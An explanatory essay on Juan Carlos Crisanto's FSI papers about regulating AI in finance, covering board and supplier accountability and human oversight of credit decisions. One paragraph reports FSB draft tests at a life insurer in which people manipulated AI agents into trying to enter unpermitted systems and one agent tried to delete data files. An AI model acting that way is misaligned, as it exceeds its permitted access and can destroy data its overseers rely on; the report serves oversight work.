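# Juan Carlos Crisanto on governance, accountability and human oversight of AI in finance

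## Crisanto's papers and the claim that existing financial rules cover most AI risks

Juan Carlos Crisanto is Deputy Chair of the Financial Stability Institute (FSI), part of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). The FSI helps financial authorities, the public bodies that regulate or supervise banks, insurers and other financial firms, to put international standards into practice. Crisanto earned a law degree in Peru and a master's at the London School of Economics, and headed the regulation department of Peru's banking, insurance and pensions supervisor before joining the BIS in August 2001. According to his BIS profile, he runs the institute day to day, oversees its outreach and online learning tool, and carries out the Chair's decisions on policy work.

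He is also the lead author of two papers on artificial intelligence in finance. Authorities are free to ignore the papers' recommendations, because the FSI has no power to make rules. Both papers also carry a notice that the authors speak for themselves, and that neither the BIS nor the standard-setting committees based in Basel necessarily share their views.

The first paper, *Regulating AI in the financial sector* (Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues, 2024), updates a 2021 review of AI guidance by Jermy Prenio and Jeffery Yong, who also co-wrote the new one. The authors combined desk research with talks with financial firms and authorities, and looked mainly at newer guidance from Brazil, China, the European Union, Qatar, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their main example is underwriting, which means deciding whether an applicant gets a loan or an insurance policy, and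 at what price. They reviewed documents and opinions but did not measure how well firms comply, and they call the available data on AI use in finance "anecdotal at best".

The second paper, *In data we trust?* (Crisanto, Currat and colleagues, 2026), has a narrower subject. It examines the data that AI systems use and what authorities in China, the EU, Singapore, the UK and the US expect of firms that use it. Crisanto is the only author the two papers share.

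### The argument of the 2024 paper

Financial regulators have not agreed on a single definition of AI, but most lean towards that of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which describes a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. This covers machine-learning credit scoring as well as generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content from a prompt, and agentic AI, which plans and carries out a series of actions with limited human involvement.

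Crisanto and colleagues went through the harms that AI could do in a bank or an insurer and found that each fits a category of risk supervisors already use. An insurer whose model learned from old data may underprice its policies when a new disease breaks out, which is ordinary insurance risk. Many firms with similar models and data may react to a shock in the same way, which is herding, a long-standing worry about financial stability. A lender with biased data may turn down the wrong people, which falls under conduct rules, the rules on how firms treat their customers. They concede that AI makes some of these risks worse, especially model risk, because of poor explainability, meaning that it can be hard to make clear how a system got from its inputs to its output. But they write that on the whole AI "currently does not appear to present new ones".

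This claim is in some tension with their box on generative AI, where they mention "unique risks" that arise when people treat a model as though it could think or feel. They still regard the dangers of generative AI as mainly an extension of model risk, and a supervisor could probably treat these risks as cases of misled customers or over-trusting staff. Even so, their claim depends partly on the word "currently".

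On this view, financial regulation already deals with the few themes that recur in AI guidance written for all industries. Supervisors long ago moved from checking compliance with detailed rules towards asking whether a firm controls its risks, whatever technology it uses. Rules based on this approach are technology-neutral, so they apply in the same way to a spreadsheet and a neural network. Two sets of rules are especially relevant to AI. Rules on model risk management cover how a firm tests, documents and controls its models so that their errors do not harm the firm or its customers. Third-party risk rules cover the AI models, data and cloud services that a firm buys from outside companies.

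Crisanto and colleagues list the relevant rules together rather than by theme. The pairing of rules with themes below follows their discussion of each theme.

| Theme in general AI guidance | What the guidance asks for | Financial rules that carry it |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Clear roles, with the board ultimately responsible | Governance rules; third-party risk rules for bought-in systems |
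| Reliability | Regular independent testing and monitoring | Model risk management; third-party risk rules |
| Transparency | Explanations for managers and for customers | Model risk management inside the firm; consumer protection outside it |
| Fairness | Decisions that do not discriminate, and a way to question them | Consumer protection and conduct rules |
| Data privacy and security | Consent, safe storage, resistance to attack | Consumer privacy, cyber security and operational resilience rules; third-party risk rules |

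The claim is weakest for privacy, in the bottom row. Much of privacy law comes from outside finance, and data protection authorities usually enforce it. Crisanto and colleagues acknowledged in 2026 that financial supervisors often lack a direct mandate over privacy law.

Laws on AI are also hard to draft because the technology changes quickly. A broad definition of AI can cover basic statistical models that lenders have used for decades, while a narrow one soon goes out of date. Crisanto and his 2024 co-authors therefore prefer rules that set the outcome regulators want without specifying the technology.

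This did not lead them to say that authorities can sit still. They named six areas where authorities may need to clarify, revise or add to what they have. Some of this could take the form of supervisory guidance, a statement of what an authority expects of firms, usually less binding than a regulation. They put most weight on uses with higher risk or a large effect on customers, in line with the principle of proportionality, under which requirements get stricter as the stakes rise. The six areas are:

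1. Governance: a clear split of roles across the whole life of an AI system, and perhaps a statement of what people must do in its decisions.
2. Expertise and skills, up to and including the board. A firm need not hire data scientists for low-risk uses.
3. Model risk management. Authorities with guidance in place could set out how to choose and judge explanation techniques. Those whose guidance covers only the models used for regulatory purposes, or who have only general risk rules, could extend it to all models.
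4. Data governance and management, where the relevant duties are scattered across rules on models, privacy and information security, and an authority should check whether together they suffice.
5. New lenders and new arrangements, such as technology firms that lend, or banks that supply credit through another company's app.
6. The regulatory perimeter: whether to oversee directly the few large technology companies that sell cloud and AI services to everyone.

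Governance, skills, models, data and the regulatory perimeter make up a good part of what a supervisor does, which is a lot to list if existing rules already cover most AI risks. The claim seems safe for broad themes, since a bank must already control its models whether or not they are AI. It is much weaker when the rules have to be applied. A bank with a general duty to understand its models still doesn't know what would count as an adequate explanation of a credit decision made with the help of a large language model.

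### Dedicated AI rules and the case against them

The EU instead passed a dedicated law, the AI Act of 2024, which applies to all industries. It classifies some uses as high-risk, including AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness or sets their credit score, and AI that assesses risk and sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance. A company that provides such a system must meet requirements on risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cyber security. A bank that only deploys one has lighter duties and must follow the instructions, oversee and monitor the system, and keep logs.

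Also in 2024, Qatar's central bank issued a guideline solely for finance, with rules for firms that develop, buy, deploy or outsource AI. Among the authorities that Crisanto and colleagues examined, only Qatar's and several US state insurance regulators had issued regulations specifically for AI in financial firms. The Qatari guideline and the EU Act define "high risk" differently. In Qatar, an AI system is high risk if it could significantly harm the firm's operations or the financial system. A model that treated many small borrowers unfairly might not qualify if it had little effect on either.

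That gap points to the best reason for dedicated rules. Much financial regulation protects the soundness of the firm, but a credit model can be profitable and well tested and still treat a group of applicants badly. Conduct rules catch some of this, but they bind the lender, and the financial supervisor often has no authority over the company that built the model. The EU Act places obligations on the builder first. Binding rules also bring enforcement powers that high-level principles lack, and they may even help investment. The 2024 paper notes that firms may be waiting to learn what regulators will restrict before they spend billions on AI applications.

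Much of the industry would rather build on existing rules. In *AI in financial services* (2026), the IRSG, an industry group for UK-based financial firms, shares the FSI authors' view that AI largely amplifies existing risks, and calls for supervision based on technology-neutral rules. The argument has force because a bank that already tests and documents its credit model, and explains refusals to applicants, would have to repeat much of that work under a second law, in different terms and perhaps for a different authority. A bank in several countries would have to do so under several definitions of AI. Some firms go further and want supervisors to focus more on the controls around a system, or on whether its decisions are fair, and less on explaining its inner workings.

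An industry group has an obvious interest in this conclusion. But general rules can also create problems for firms. Crisanto and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the Basel Committee, the global standard-setter for bank supervision, which found that some banks were holding back on AI because they did not know what supervisors expected on matters such as accountability, fairness and explainability.

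Most governments favoured relying on existing rules, at least at first. The OECD surveyed 49 jurisdictions in the first quarter of 2024 for *Regulatory approaches to Artificial Intelligence in finance*, and a majority of respondents had no plans for new regulation of AI in finance in the near future. The result shows that the FSI authors' position is mainstream, but not that it is correct, because the survey recorded intentions and respondents were in effect assessing their own rules.

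The OECD's *Supervision of artificial intelligence in finance* (January 2026) again found that member countries' regulations were appropriate, and that the difficulty lay in how supervisors interpret and apply them. If so, much depends on whether supervisors can keep up with firms' use of AI. A survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance gives some reason to doubt that they can. Firms were adopting AI at more than twice the rate of their supervisors, and only two in ten regulators reported advanced adoption, according to Devdiscourse's *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns*.

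### Adoption since 2024

The 2024 paper describes a cautious industry. Most of the uses it reviewed served internal efficiency. Firms rarely used generative AI in customer-facing services, and some had banned it while they worked out safeguards. This description soon became outdated. By September 2025 about 92% of a sample of 85 EU banks used AI, mostly non-generative, according to European Banking Authority figures that Crisanto and colleagues cite. By October 2026 nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks were using generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026).

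Neither figure measures how many banks let AI decide on loans, because a bank that uses it only to summarise meetings is counted too. There is less evidence on core business, but it points the same way. Research that the European Central Bank published in November 2026 found that banks and asset managers are increasingly using AI for credit scoring, fraud detection and portfolio management, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). Firms remain cautious mainly about how much freedom they give the systems. In the speech covered by The Brussels Times, Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, said that most uses still involve limited autonomy, but that AI agents are starting to take on more discretion in areas such as trading strategies.

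### The American and European changes of 2026

In April 2026 the United States narrowed one of the rules on which the FSI authors' claim rests. Three federal bank regulators replaced the 2011 model risk guidance with a shorter text, published in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It covers traditional statistical models and AI, but a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and refers banks to their own risk management and governance practices for suitable controls. The guidance therefore still covers a machine-learning credit score, but appears not to cover a language model that reads an applicant's papers and drafts a recommendation.

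The text has limited force even for the models it covers. The regulators expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank for departing from it, but they can still act against breaches of law or unsafe practices that stem from poor control of models.

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's Vice Chair for Supervision, gave the reasons in a speech published on 1 May. Bowman (2026) argued in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* that supervisors had stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose and that new technologies may need a different approach. She expects other risk management and governance practices to cover generative and agentic AI for now. The agencies are also simplifying their guidance on third-party risk.

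The 2024 claim retains some support, because the general duty to run a bank safely still applies to every system the bank owns. But in the table above, model risk management is one of the two supports for reliability and the only one for transparency inside the firm. US regulators no longer apply it to the systems that are hardest to explain, although Crisanto and colleagues had urged authorities to pay close attention to this kind of control for those systems. If, as Bowman argues, generative AI is novel enough to need a different approach, it is also harder to maintain their view that the technology only heightens familiar risks.

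It is still undecided what will fill the gap. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complained that bankers must now sort out many of the concerns about AI, especially agentic AI, by themselves. In July, the agencies were still planning their request for information on generative and agentic AI, according to *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a note by the consultancy CRA. That month, in *Opening Remarks on Sound Practices for Artificial Intelligence*, Bowman (2026) presented the Financial Stability Board's consultation report on responsible AI adoption. The Board, an international body of financial authorities, plans to complete the report by the end of 2026.

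The European Union has delayed part of its dedicated AI rules. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under EU product safety law. The 2027 date applies to credit assessment, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms, and to the pricing of life and health insurance. A system lawfully on the market before the new date can stay there without extra obligations as long as its design does not change significantly.

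EU lawmakers gave practical reasons for the delay and did not reject the duties themselves. Technical standards came late, several countries had not set up their national authorities in time, and compliance was proving more burdensome than expected. But for sixteen months longer than planned, European lenders will run their credit models without the Act's high-risk duties, mainly under existing financial and data protection rules, so the 2024 position applies there by default for now.

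### The turn in the 2026 paper

The second FSI paper starts with a finding similar to the first's. Crisanto and colleagues report that authorities address AI data risks largely through established guidance on data management and model risk, supplemented by rules on cyber security, outsourcing and consumer protection. (For the United States they cite the 2011 model guidance, which regulators replaced a month after the paper appeared.) But this paper reaches a different conclusion, calling existing policy responses "often piecemeal" because guidance tends to address either models or data management and is not necessarily tailored to AI in either case. Crisanto and colleagues write that a comprehensive policy framework for AI data issues would be "particularly beneficial" over time.

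There are three reasons for this. Some laws require things that the technology cannot yet do. For example, a customer may have the right to have personal data erased, but removing it from a language model that has already trained on it can be very difficult. Financial supervisors also often have no authority to say how data protection law applies. Finally, banks mostly buy their generative models from large technology companies, so they cannot see what data the models were trained on.

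The proposal concerns only data and has no timetable, and its "framework" might consist entirely of guidance. Three of the four authors are also new, so the proposal doesn't necessarily reflect a change of mind. But the 2024 advice on data was to check whether existing rules were enough, whereas the 2026 authors think that frameworks designed for earlier forms of AI may not fully capture generative AI.

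The 2026 paper also contains evidence, to which neither side of the dispute gives much weight, that banks can be slow to comply with an existing rule even when it fits the problem. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee wrote principles on how banks should gather and report data about their risks, and supervisors now treat them as a key reference for data in AI. The world's largest banks were supposed to follow them in full by early 2016, but when the Committee reported in 2023, only two of the 31 banks it had assessed complied fully with every principle. The causes of the delay included old and fragmented computer systems, and boards and senior managers who paid too little attention to data.

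## Who answers for an AI system: the board, senior managers and suppliers

Crisanto and colleagues report in their 2024 paper that authorities already hold boards and senior managers ultimately accountable for everything a bank or insurer does, including work it hands to outside companies, and that this covers AI too. When an AI system causes harm, the supervisor holds the people who run the firm responsible, even if an employee or a supplier made the mistake. Directors have to make sure that somebody competent checks the model, but they don't have to do it themselves.

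The authors' own advice is more modest than the rule. They say authorities may need to clarify roles and expertise, and they want the roles to cover an AI system's design, delivery and deployment.

### Roles, records and expertise

Crisanto and colleagues distinguish three roles in underwriting. The model owner, a person or a team, has overall responsibility for how the firm develops, introduces and uses the model. Model developers build, test and document it. Model users are the credit officers or insurance underwriters who rely on its output when deciding on applications. The owner's responsibility needs to continue after launch because a model that passed every test can go wrong a year later, when different people start applying for loans.

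The firm also has to keep records from before and after deployment. The guidance that the authors reviewed mentions logs of who did what and when, changes to the model, earlier versions of the code, and the original data used to develop and retrain the model. If a customer complains in October about a refusal in March, the bank can find out which version of the model was running and who approved it. Without such records, a board would have trouble showing that anyone had done their job. This is harder now that firms can develop AI applications faster than before, because their internal checks still take longer than the development.

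Crisanto and colleagues write that directors and senior managers need "a sufficient level of AI expertise or familiarity" to challenge AI-driven decisions and to see what those decisions mean for the firm's strategy. The Central Bank of Brazil, for example, wants boards to understand the limits of the models behind risk assessments, particularly models from outside vendors. Firms also need staff who can build and run the systems, and other staff with enough skill to check that work independently.

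The authors leave it to the authorities to decide how much expertise is sufficient, which is probably the vaguest part of their position. A director who can't read code can still ask how refusal rates changed after the last update, and who checked. But a board could also appoint one member with a technology background and do nothing more, and the 2024 paper gives a supervisor no basis for judging whether that is enough.

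### A bought model and a shopping app

Many firms don't build their own AI models. In a 2023 survey that Crisanto and colleagues cite, 78% of 1,240 respondents from business organisations in 87 jurisdictions used AI models from outside suppliers, and 53% used only those. The survey covered all industries, so it is only a rough guide to finance. An older survey of small and mid-sized US financial institutions found that 20% had no in-house credit modelling staff.

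Suppose that a bank buys a credit model from a large AI company, which built it on its own general-purpose model. The bank adapts it with its own loan records and offers the loans through a shopping app that another company runs. Each party controls part of what happens to an applicant:

| Party | What it controls | What it may be unable to see |
|---|---|---|
| Board and senior management | Whether to buy the model, how much risk to accept, who holds which role | How the model works, beyond what staff and the supplier report |
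| Model owner at the bank | Testing, approval and monitoring | The supplier's code and training data |
| Credit officer | The decision in a single case, if the bank's process leaves room for judgement | Why the model gave this score |
| AI company | The general-purpose model, its training data and its updates | How the bank uses the scores |
| App operator | What the applicant sees on the screen | How the bank reached its decision |

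Now the AI company updates its general-purpose model, and the bank starts to refuse more self-employed people, many of whom would have repaid. The supervisor holds the bank's board responsible. It is much less clear who answers to a rejected applicant. She deals with the app, whose operator took no part in the decision. The bank made the decision but may not know that an update caused it. The AI company could find out, but it has never heard of her, and the financial supervisor may have no authority over it.

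In banking-as-a-service, a bank lends through another company's product, such as an app. Crisanto and colleagues find it unclear who in this chain should ensure that customers get an explanation and can hold someone to account, and they note that a bought-in AI model complicates this further. The app's operator may fall outside financial regulation altogether. In similar insurance arrangements, a large technology company sells policies on behalf of insurers and may also supply them with cloud services or data.

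Some technology companies sell cloud and AI services to banks and also compete with those banks as lenders. These lenders often face different rules from banks, which may be reasonable where their risks differ. Crisanto and his co-authors advise checking whether those rules cover what authorities expect of AI.

### Answering for what a supplier won't show

A bank may struggle to answer for a model that its supplier won't let it examine. Crisanto and colleagues call the principle of ultimate accountability sound but hard to apply to AI, because suppliers treat code and other details as trade secrets and forcing them to disclose these could discourage innovation. They also cite a Stanford study that scored ten leading developers of general-purpose models on 100 indicators of transparency. The average score was 37 and the best was 54.

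One argument is that no bank has to buy a model it can't examine, and that a board which must answer for the consequences has good reason to demand evidence before it signs. This would probably work quite well in a competitive market. But four companies, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, owned 97 of the 163 general-purpose models released between 2019 and 2023, and some insurers have remarked on the market power of the big suppliers. A small lender that asks for better terms may be refused.

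Contracts are still the usual way to hold suppliers accountable. Authorities expect them to require the supplier to provide test results, evidence that the model suits the bank's purpose, and a statement of the model's assumptions and limits. Suppliers should also keep monitoring the model and adjust it when necessary, and in some jurisdictions the contract must let the supervisor audit them. The bank should validate a bought model to the same standard as its own. But a supplier can only provide information it has, and one that tested its model for general use may know very little about how it scores self-employed borrowers.

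A bank can also test the model from the outside. Crisanto and colleagues mention two methods from the 2011 US model risk guidance, which regulators have since replaced. In sensitivity analysis, the bank changes one input and checks how the output changes. It might submit the same application twice, once as an employee and once as a self-employed person with the same income. In benchmarking, it compares the model's results with those of another model, such as a simple scorecard of its own. Either method could have caught the problem in the example if the bank had known about the update and repeated the test afterwards. But the tests would show only that the model had become harsher on the self-employed, not why, and they work only for differences that somebody thought to test. Generative models are even harder to test because they can give different answers to the same input.

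#### Dividing responsibility with the supplier

Technology companies that sell AI to financial firms have instead proposed dividing responsibility according to what each side controls, an idea borrowed from cloud computing. The supplier would be responsible for documenting the base model, and the bank for how it retrains and uses that model. This is appealing because each side would answer only for things it can change.

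Crisanto and colleagues doubt that it is enough for lending and insurance. They think it could work for reliability, because a bank can monitor how the model performs on its own customers. Even that seems optimistic for credit, because a bank sees whether its borrowers repay but not whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it can easily miss the error in the example.

Their main doubt is about procedural fairness, meaning that customers are told about a decision and can question it. If the base model influenced a refusal more than the bank's own changes did, the bank may be unable to explain the refusal. Customers would probably blame the bank anyway. If suppliers had to tell customers about their part in a decision, financial authorities would have to identify and oversee those suppliers, so carrying out the technology companies' own proposal would bring technology companies under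 supervision.

Dividing responsibility is also difficult in practice, because it works best when the parties can tell whose part failed. In the example, the refusals might come from the update, the bank's old loan records, or both in combination, and the parties might argue about the cause for months.

#### Supervising suppliers directly

Most authorities still supervise suppliers indirectly, by making each bank manage its own. Crisanto and colleagues see a growing case for direct oversight, at least of the largest suppliers, because a bank may not know how well its supplier controls risk and no single bank can deal with a failure that hits many firms at once. A few jurisdictions have moved toward direct oversight. In November 2025 the EU's financial authorities designated 19 technology suppliers as critical under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, including the cloud businesses of Amazon,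 Google and Microsoft. The UK has a comparable regime, but the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained in January 2026 that the government had not yet designated any suppliers.

Direct oversight of this kind would do little for the self-employed applicant. It is meant to keep services running and secure, so a supervisor who can inspect a cloud company's backup systems may have no power to ask how the company's language model treats people with irregular incomes. The EU's AI Act is more useful here because it will require the provider of a high-risk system to give information about the system to the firms that deploy it. That duty has moved to December 2027 for credit models.

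Using several suppliers may not help as much as it seems to, either. In response to a Financial Stability Board consultation, AI Standards Lab argued that models from different vendors can still fail in the same way. Each bank could then act sensibly and comply with every rule while the sector built up a risk that no single bank would notice. AI Standards Lab suggested that supervisors might have to watch for this themselves.

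#### Accountability for data

In their 2026 paper, Crisanto and colleagues argue that an organisation should take responsibility for how it obtains, processes and uses the data behind its models, and that it needs clear roles for data just as it does for models. They suggest that supervisors ask for more openness about data lineage (a record of where data came from and what happened to it on the way) and for closer monitoring of suppliers.

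This strengthens the objection about suppliers. A bank can test a model's behaviour from outside, but testing can't reliably show whether the supplier had the right to use the personal data used to train it, so the bank has to rely on what the supplier says. The authors see guidance as a way to improve this, but guidance for banks places no new duty on the supplier.

### What authorities now ask of boards

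The most detailed international text on these questions comes from the Financial Stability Board, or FSB, which is a separate body from Crisanto's FSI. The draft of the FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) appeared in June, and the final version followed on 15 October. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists its twelve practices. Four concern the organisation as a whole:

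- strategic direction and oversight from the top
- clear responsibilities
- a risk framework with records of where the firm uses AI
- the ability to adapt as the technology changes

The other eight concern particular uses of AI. They cover risk assessment, the choice of model, data, explainability, performance, human oversight, cyber security and suppliers.

Much of this resembles the 2024 FSI paper, but the FSB addresses firms, while Crisanto and his co-authors mostly advise authorities. The FSB is also more specific about the board's job. In the June draft, it expects governance at the top to inform decisions about whether to adopt an AI technology and on what scale, in line with the risks the firm is willing to take. It also points out that not using AI has risks, such as a bank getting worse at spotting fraud. It wants firms to consider supplier concentration, the rest of the supply chain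 and how to keep operating if a service fails.

The draft suggested that a firm should be able to provide an AI-enabled service manually during a disruption. AI Standards Lab questioned whether it could, since staff who leave a task to AI may lose the skill to do it. The final report lists loss of skills among the risks, according to DIGIT.

The FSB's draft report also describes tests at a large life insurer in which people could manipulate AI agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. Under the draft, institutions and individuals would keep ultimate accountability even if machines did most of the monitoring of other machines, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*.

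The draft had also advised firms to treat agents as "synthetic employees" and adapt their staff controls for them. The FSB dropped this from the final text, as The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports, and now tells firms to recognise that agents don't reason like humans. This seems right for accountability too. A bank can discipline an employee, and a regulator can sometimes ban one, but neither sanction works on software. A manager who thinks of the agent as a junior colleague may also be tempted to blame it when something goes wrong.

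The practices are voluntary, and firms can adapt them to their size and risks. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026) asked the FSB to keep them that way and said that neither the practices nor the case studies should become prescriptive rules. The worry is understandable, because a supervisor deciding whether a board met its general duty to manage risk will naturally look for a standard, and a list of twelve practices from an international body is a convenient one.

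In November 2025 Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, consulted on firmer guidelines for AI risk management that would apply to all financial institutions. Boards and senior managers would oversee AI risk, and each firm would keep an inventory of its AI uses and rate them by their impact, their complexity and how heavily the firm relies on them. Crisanto and his co-authors discuss documentation mainly for individual models, whereas an inventory shows the board all of the firm's AI uses, including tools that a department bought without telling anyone. The central bank can take a breach of its guidelines into account when it assesses a firm, although a breach is not an offence.

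The UK goes furthest on personal accountability. Crisanto and his co-authors discuss the board and senior management as a group, but the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime requires banks and insurers to put a named senior manager in charge of each important area. When a firm breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can take action against that manager if they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The Treasury Committee found in January 2026 that firms needed more clarity on how this applies to AI. It asked the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises how firms treat customers, to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on who is accountable for harm from AI and how much assurance senior managers should have about the AI.

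In October the regulator published *AI in financial services: good practice and areas for improvement* (2026), which collects examples from its supervision, industry contacts and AI testing programmes. The examples show managers what the regulator approves and disapproves of, but in a disputed case the regulator would still have to decide what was reasonable for the manager involved.

The reasonable-steps test may be the fairest answer to the objection about suppliers, because it depends on what the manager could have done. A manager who bought the model in the example, insisted on notice of updates and repeated the tests after each one would have a decent defence, even without seeing the supplier's code, but one who relied on the sales presentation would not. However, managers may collect paperwork to protect themselves, or turn down useful systems because the personal risk is too high.

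## What part people must play in AI decisions

Managers who must show they took reasonable steps will often point to a person who checks the AI's decisions, and many authorities want such a person too. Crisanto and colleagues report that AI guidance emphasises human intervention to limit harmful outcomes, especially where the AI's output could strongly affect customers. The guidance also relies on people where a model can't detect or correct its own errors, and it treats human oversight and continuous monitoring as necessary to keep a system working as intended.

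All of this guidance comes from other people. The authors themselves suggest only tentatively that governance frameworks "might need to specify" the role of human intervention, and they don't say what that role should be or for which decisions.

### Three ways to involve a person in a loan decision

The 2024 paper defines three concepts from the guidance. Human-in-the-loop means that a person intervenes in the AI system's decision cycle. Human-on-the-loop means that people intervene during the system's design and in later reviews, but not in each decision. Human-in-control, the most recent of the three, means that people keep the primary role in critical decisions.

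Suppose a café owner applies for a loan to refit her kitchen, and the bank's model rates her a poor risk because her income halved last spring.

- **Human-in-the-loop:** The score goes to a credit officer before she gets an answer. The officer opens the file, sees that roadworks had closed her street for three months, and approves the loan.
- **Human-on-the-loop:** Staff chose the data and the cut-off score before launch, and the system refuses her within seconds. At a quarterly review they may notice that the model overreacts to short drops in income, and correct it. The next café owner benefits, but the bank has already turned this one down.
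- **Human-in-control:** The bank decides which decisions are critical and keeps those for people. It might let the system approve small loans alone and leave refusals to officers, who treat the score as one piece of evidence.

Human-in-control is the hardest to pin down, because a bank could define "critical" so narrowly that hardly any loan qualifies.

The terms aren't settled either. In its June draft, the FSB uses "human-on-the-loop" for people who step in periodically or when necessary, for example when the system has low confidence in its output. Under that definition, the café owner might still reach an officer. A supervisor who finds the term in a bank's policy would have to ask whether anyone can step in before the customer gets an answer.

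### The power to stop a system

The most concrete rule that Crisanto and colleagues cite is from Qatar, where the central bank's guideline requires a firm to give the human overseer of a high-risk AI system the tools and authority to intervene in its operation, or to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar. A supervisor can check this fairly easily by asking to see the button and finding out whether the overseer needs permission to press it.

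Stopping a system prevents further harm, but only once somebody notices the fault, and it doesn't help the people the system has already refused. The bank also needs another way to handle applications while the system is off, or the overseer will hesitate to stop it. The FSB's draft also allows for a gradual shutdown, in which people take work back from the system in stages. Qatar defines high risk so narrowly that the rule may not cover the café owner's case.

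The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems, which will apply to credit scoring from December 2027. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware that they may tend to rely too much on the system. The bank that deploys the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But the Act doesn't require a person to approve each loan, so a bank could probably comply while lending automatically if it supervised the system well.

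### What review costs

Firms buy AI largely to work faster with fewer people, and human review reduces that gain. Crisanto and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and add that a system that accepts loan or insurance applications by itself could be seen as contradicting a requirement for human intervention.

AI can save a lot of time. The FSB's draft describes an insurer that receives about 4,000 requests a month for a preliminary underwriting assessment. Turnaround used to take one working day for simple cases and two or three for complex ones, and with AI it takes about 45 seconds. The system only drafts the assessment, which the underwriting team then reviews. The 45 seconds presumably excludes that review, since it would be too little time for a careful one.

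A calculation with invented figures shows how much depends on which cases people review. Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications a day, each review takes five minutes, and reviewers work eight-hour days.

| Applications that people review | Reviews a day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 10,000 | About 104 |
| The 5% that are borderline | 500 | About 5 |
| The borderline 5%, plus a random 1% of the rest | 595 | About 6 |

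Reviewing only the borderline cases saves work, but it catches the model's errors only if those cases get borderline scores. If the model rated the café owner as clearly a poor risk, nobody would open her file. The same applies to the self-employed borrowers whom a bank started refusing after its supplier updated the model. Checking a random sample of the other cases would take about one more reviewer and give the bank a chance to spot such a pattern, though most of the people affected would still get the wrong decision.

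Automatic approval breaks a rule that requires a person in every decision. If a rule requires only that people design the system and review decisions later, automatic approval is allowed, and the remaining question is how many cases to check. Crisanto and colleagues leave this open. The FSB's draft gives the choice to boards and senior managers, who could, for example, prohibit fully automated decisions in critical business areas.

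There is a good case for automating loan approvals more freely than refusals, because a bank finds out when a borrower it approved defaults, but not when an applicant it refused would have repaid. This isn't a complete answer, because a loan that someone can't repay harms the borrower as well as the bank.

### Whether reviewers catch errors

Human review is only worth doing if it catches mistakes. The FSB's draft lists several misconceptions that can undermine oversight, including the belief that human involvement ensures oversight is effective. It also warns of automation bias, or trusting a system's output without thinking critically about it.

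*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports the experiment closest to bank lending. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from either an AI designed to be fair or a generic one that discriminated. They were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. One likely reason is that discrimination is a pattern across many cases, and somebody who judges applications one at a time may never see it.

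An experiment in radiology shows more clearly how often people accept wrong outputs. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from about 82% to about 45%. Credit officers do different work, so these figures don't apply to them, but they are probably prone to the same effect.

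The FSB's draft describes a medium-sized bank that uses generative AI to extract figures from small businesses' documents and draft the case for a loan, which human approvers then consider. Preparing a preliminary proposal used to take more than a day and now takes 15 minutes. The system matched manual review at finding inconsistencies and possible fraud in every test case. But its accuracy in extracting financial data was only a little over 80%, so approvers who trust the draft could easily lend based on a wrong number.

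#### Oversight as a checklist

If reviewers miss this much, a rule that requires human review can become a formality. A reviewer might click "approve" a hundred times a day while the bank records that a human was in the loop. Some officials seem to share this concern. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB consider it more important to retain overall accountability. They have a point, because managers have more reason to look for controls that work if they answer for the results and not just for having a reviewer. However, accountability mostly takes effect after the harm, so it doesn't replace a check that could have prevented it.

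The reply to the checklist criticism is that oversight can be real if firms design it properly. The FSB's draft distinguishes meaningful oversight from the "tick-the-box" kind by whether people have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. It suggests that firms:

- reward reviewers for the quality of their decisions
- train them for the stage of the system's life that they oversee
- give monitoring after launch to staff who did not build the system
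- record when reviewers override the AI, and learn from the pattern
- investigate when reviewers approve an AI agent's recommendations every time

Reviewers also need time. Authority to overrule a model is of little use to someone with thirty seconds per case.

The experiments support this reply only in part. Experience clearly helped the radiologists, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced ones got more than half of the cases wrong. In interviews after the lending and hiring experiment, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the study found they needed guidance on when to override the AI. Better incentives and clearer authority might well help, but the experiment didn't test them.

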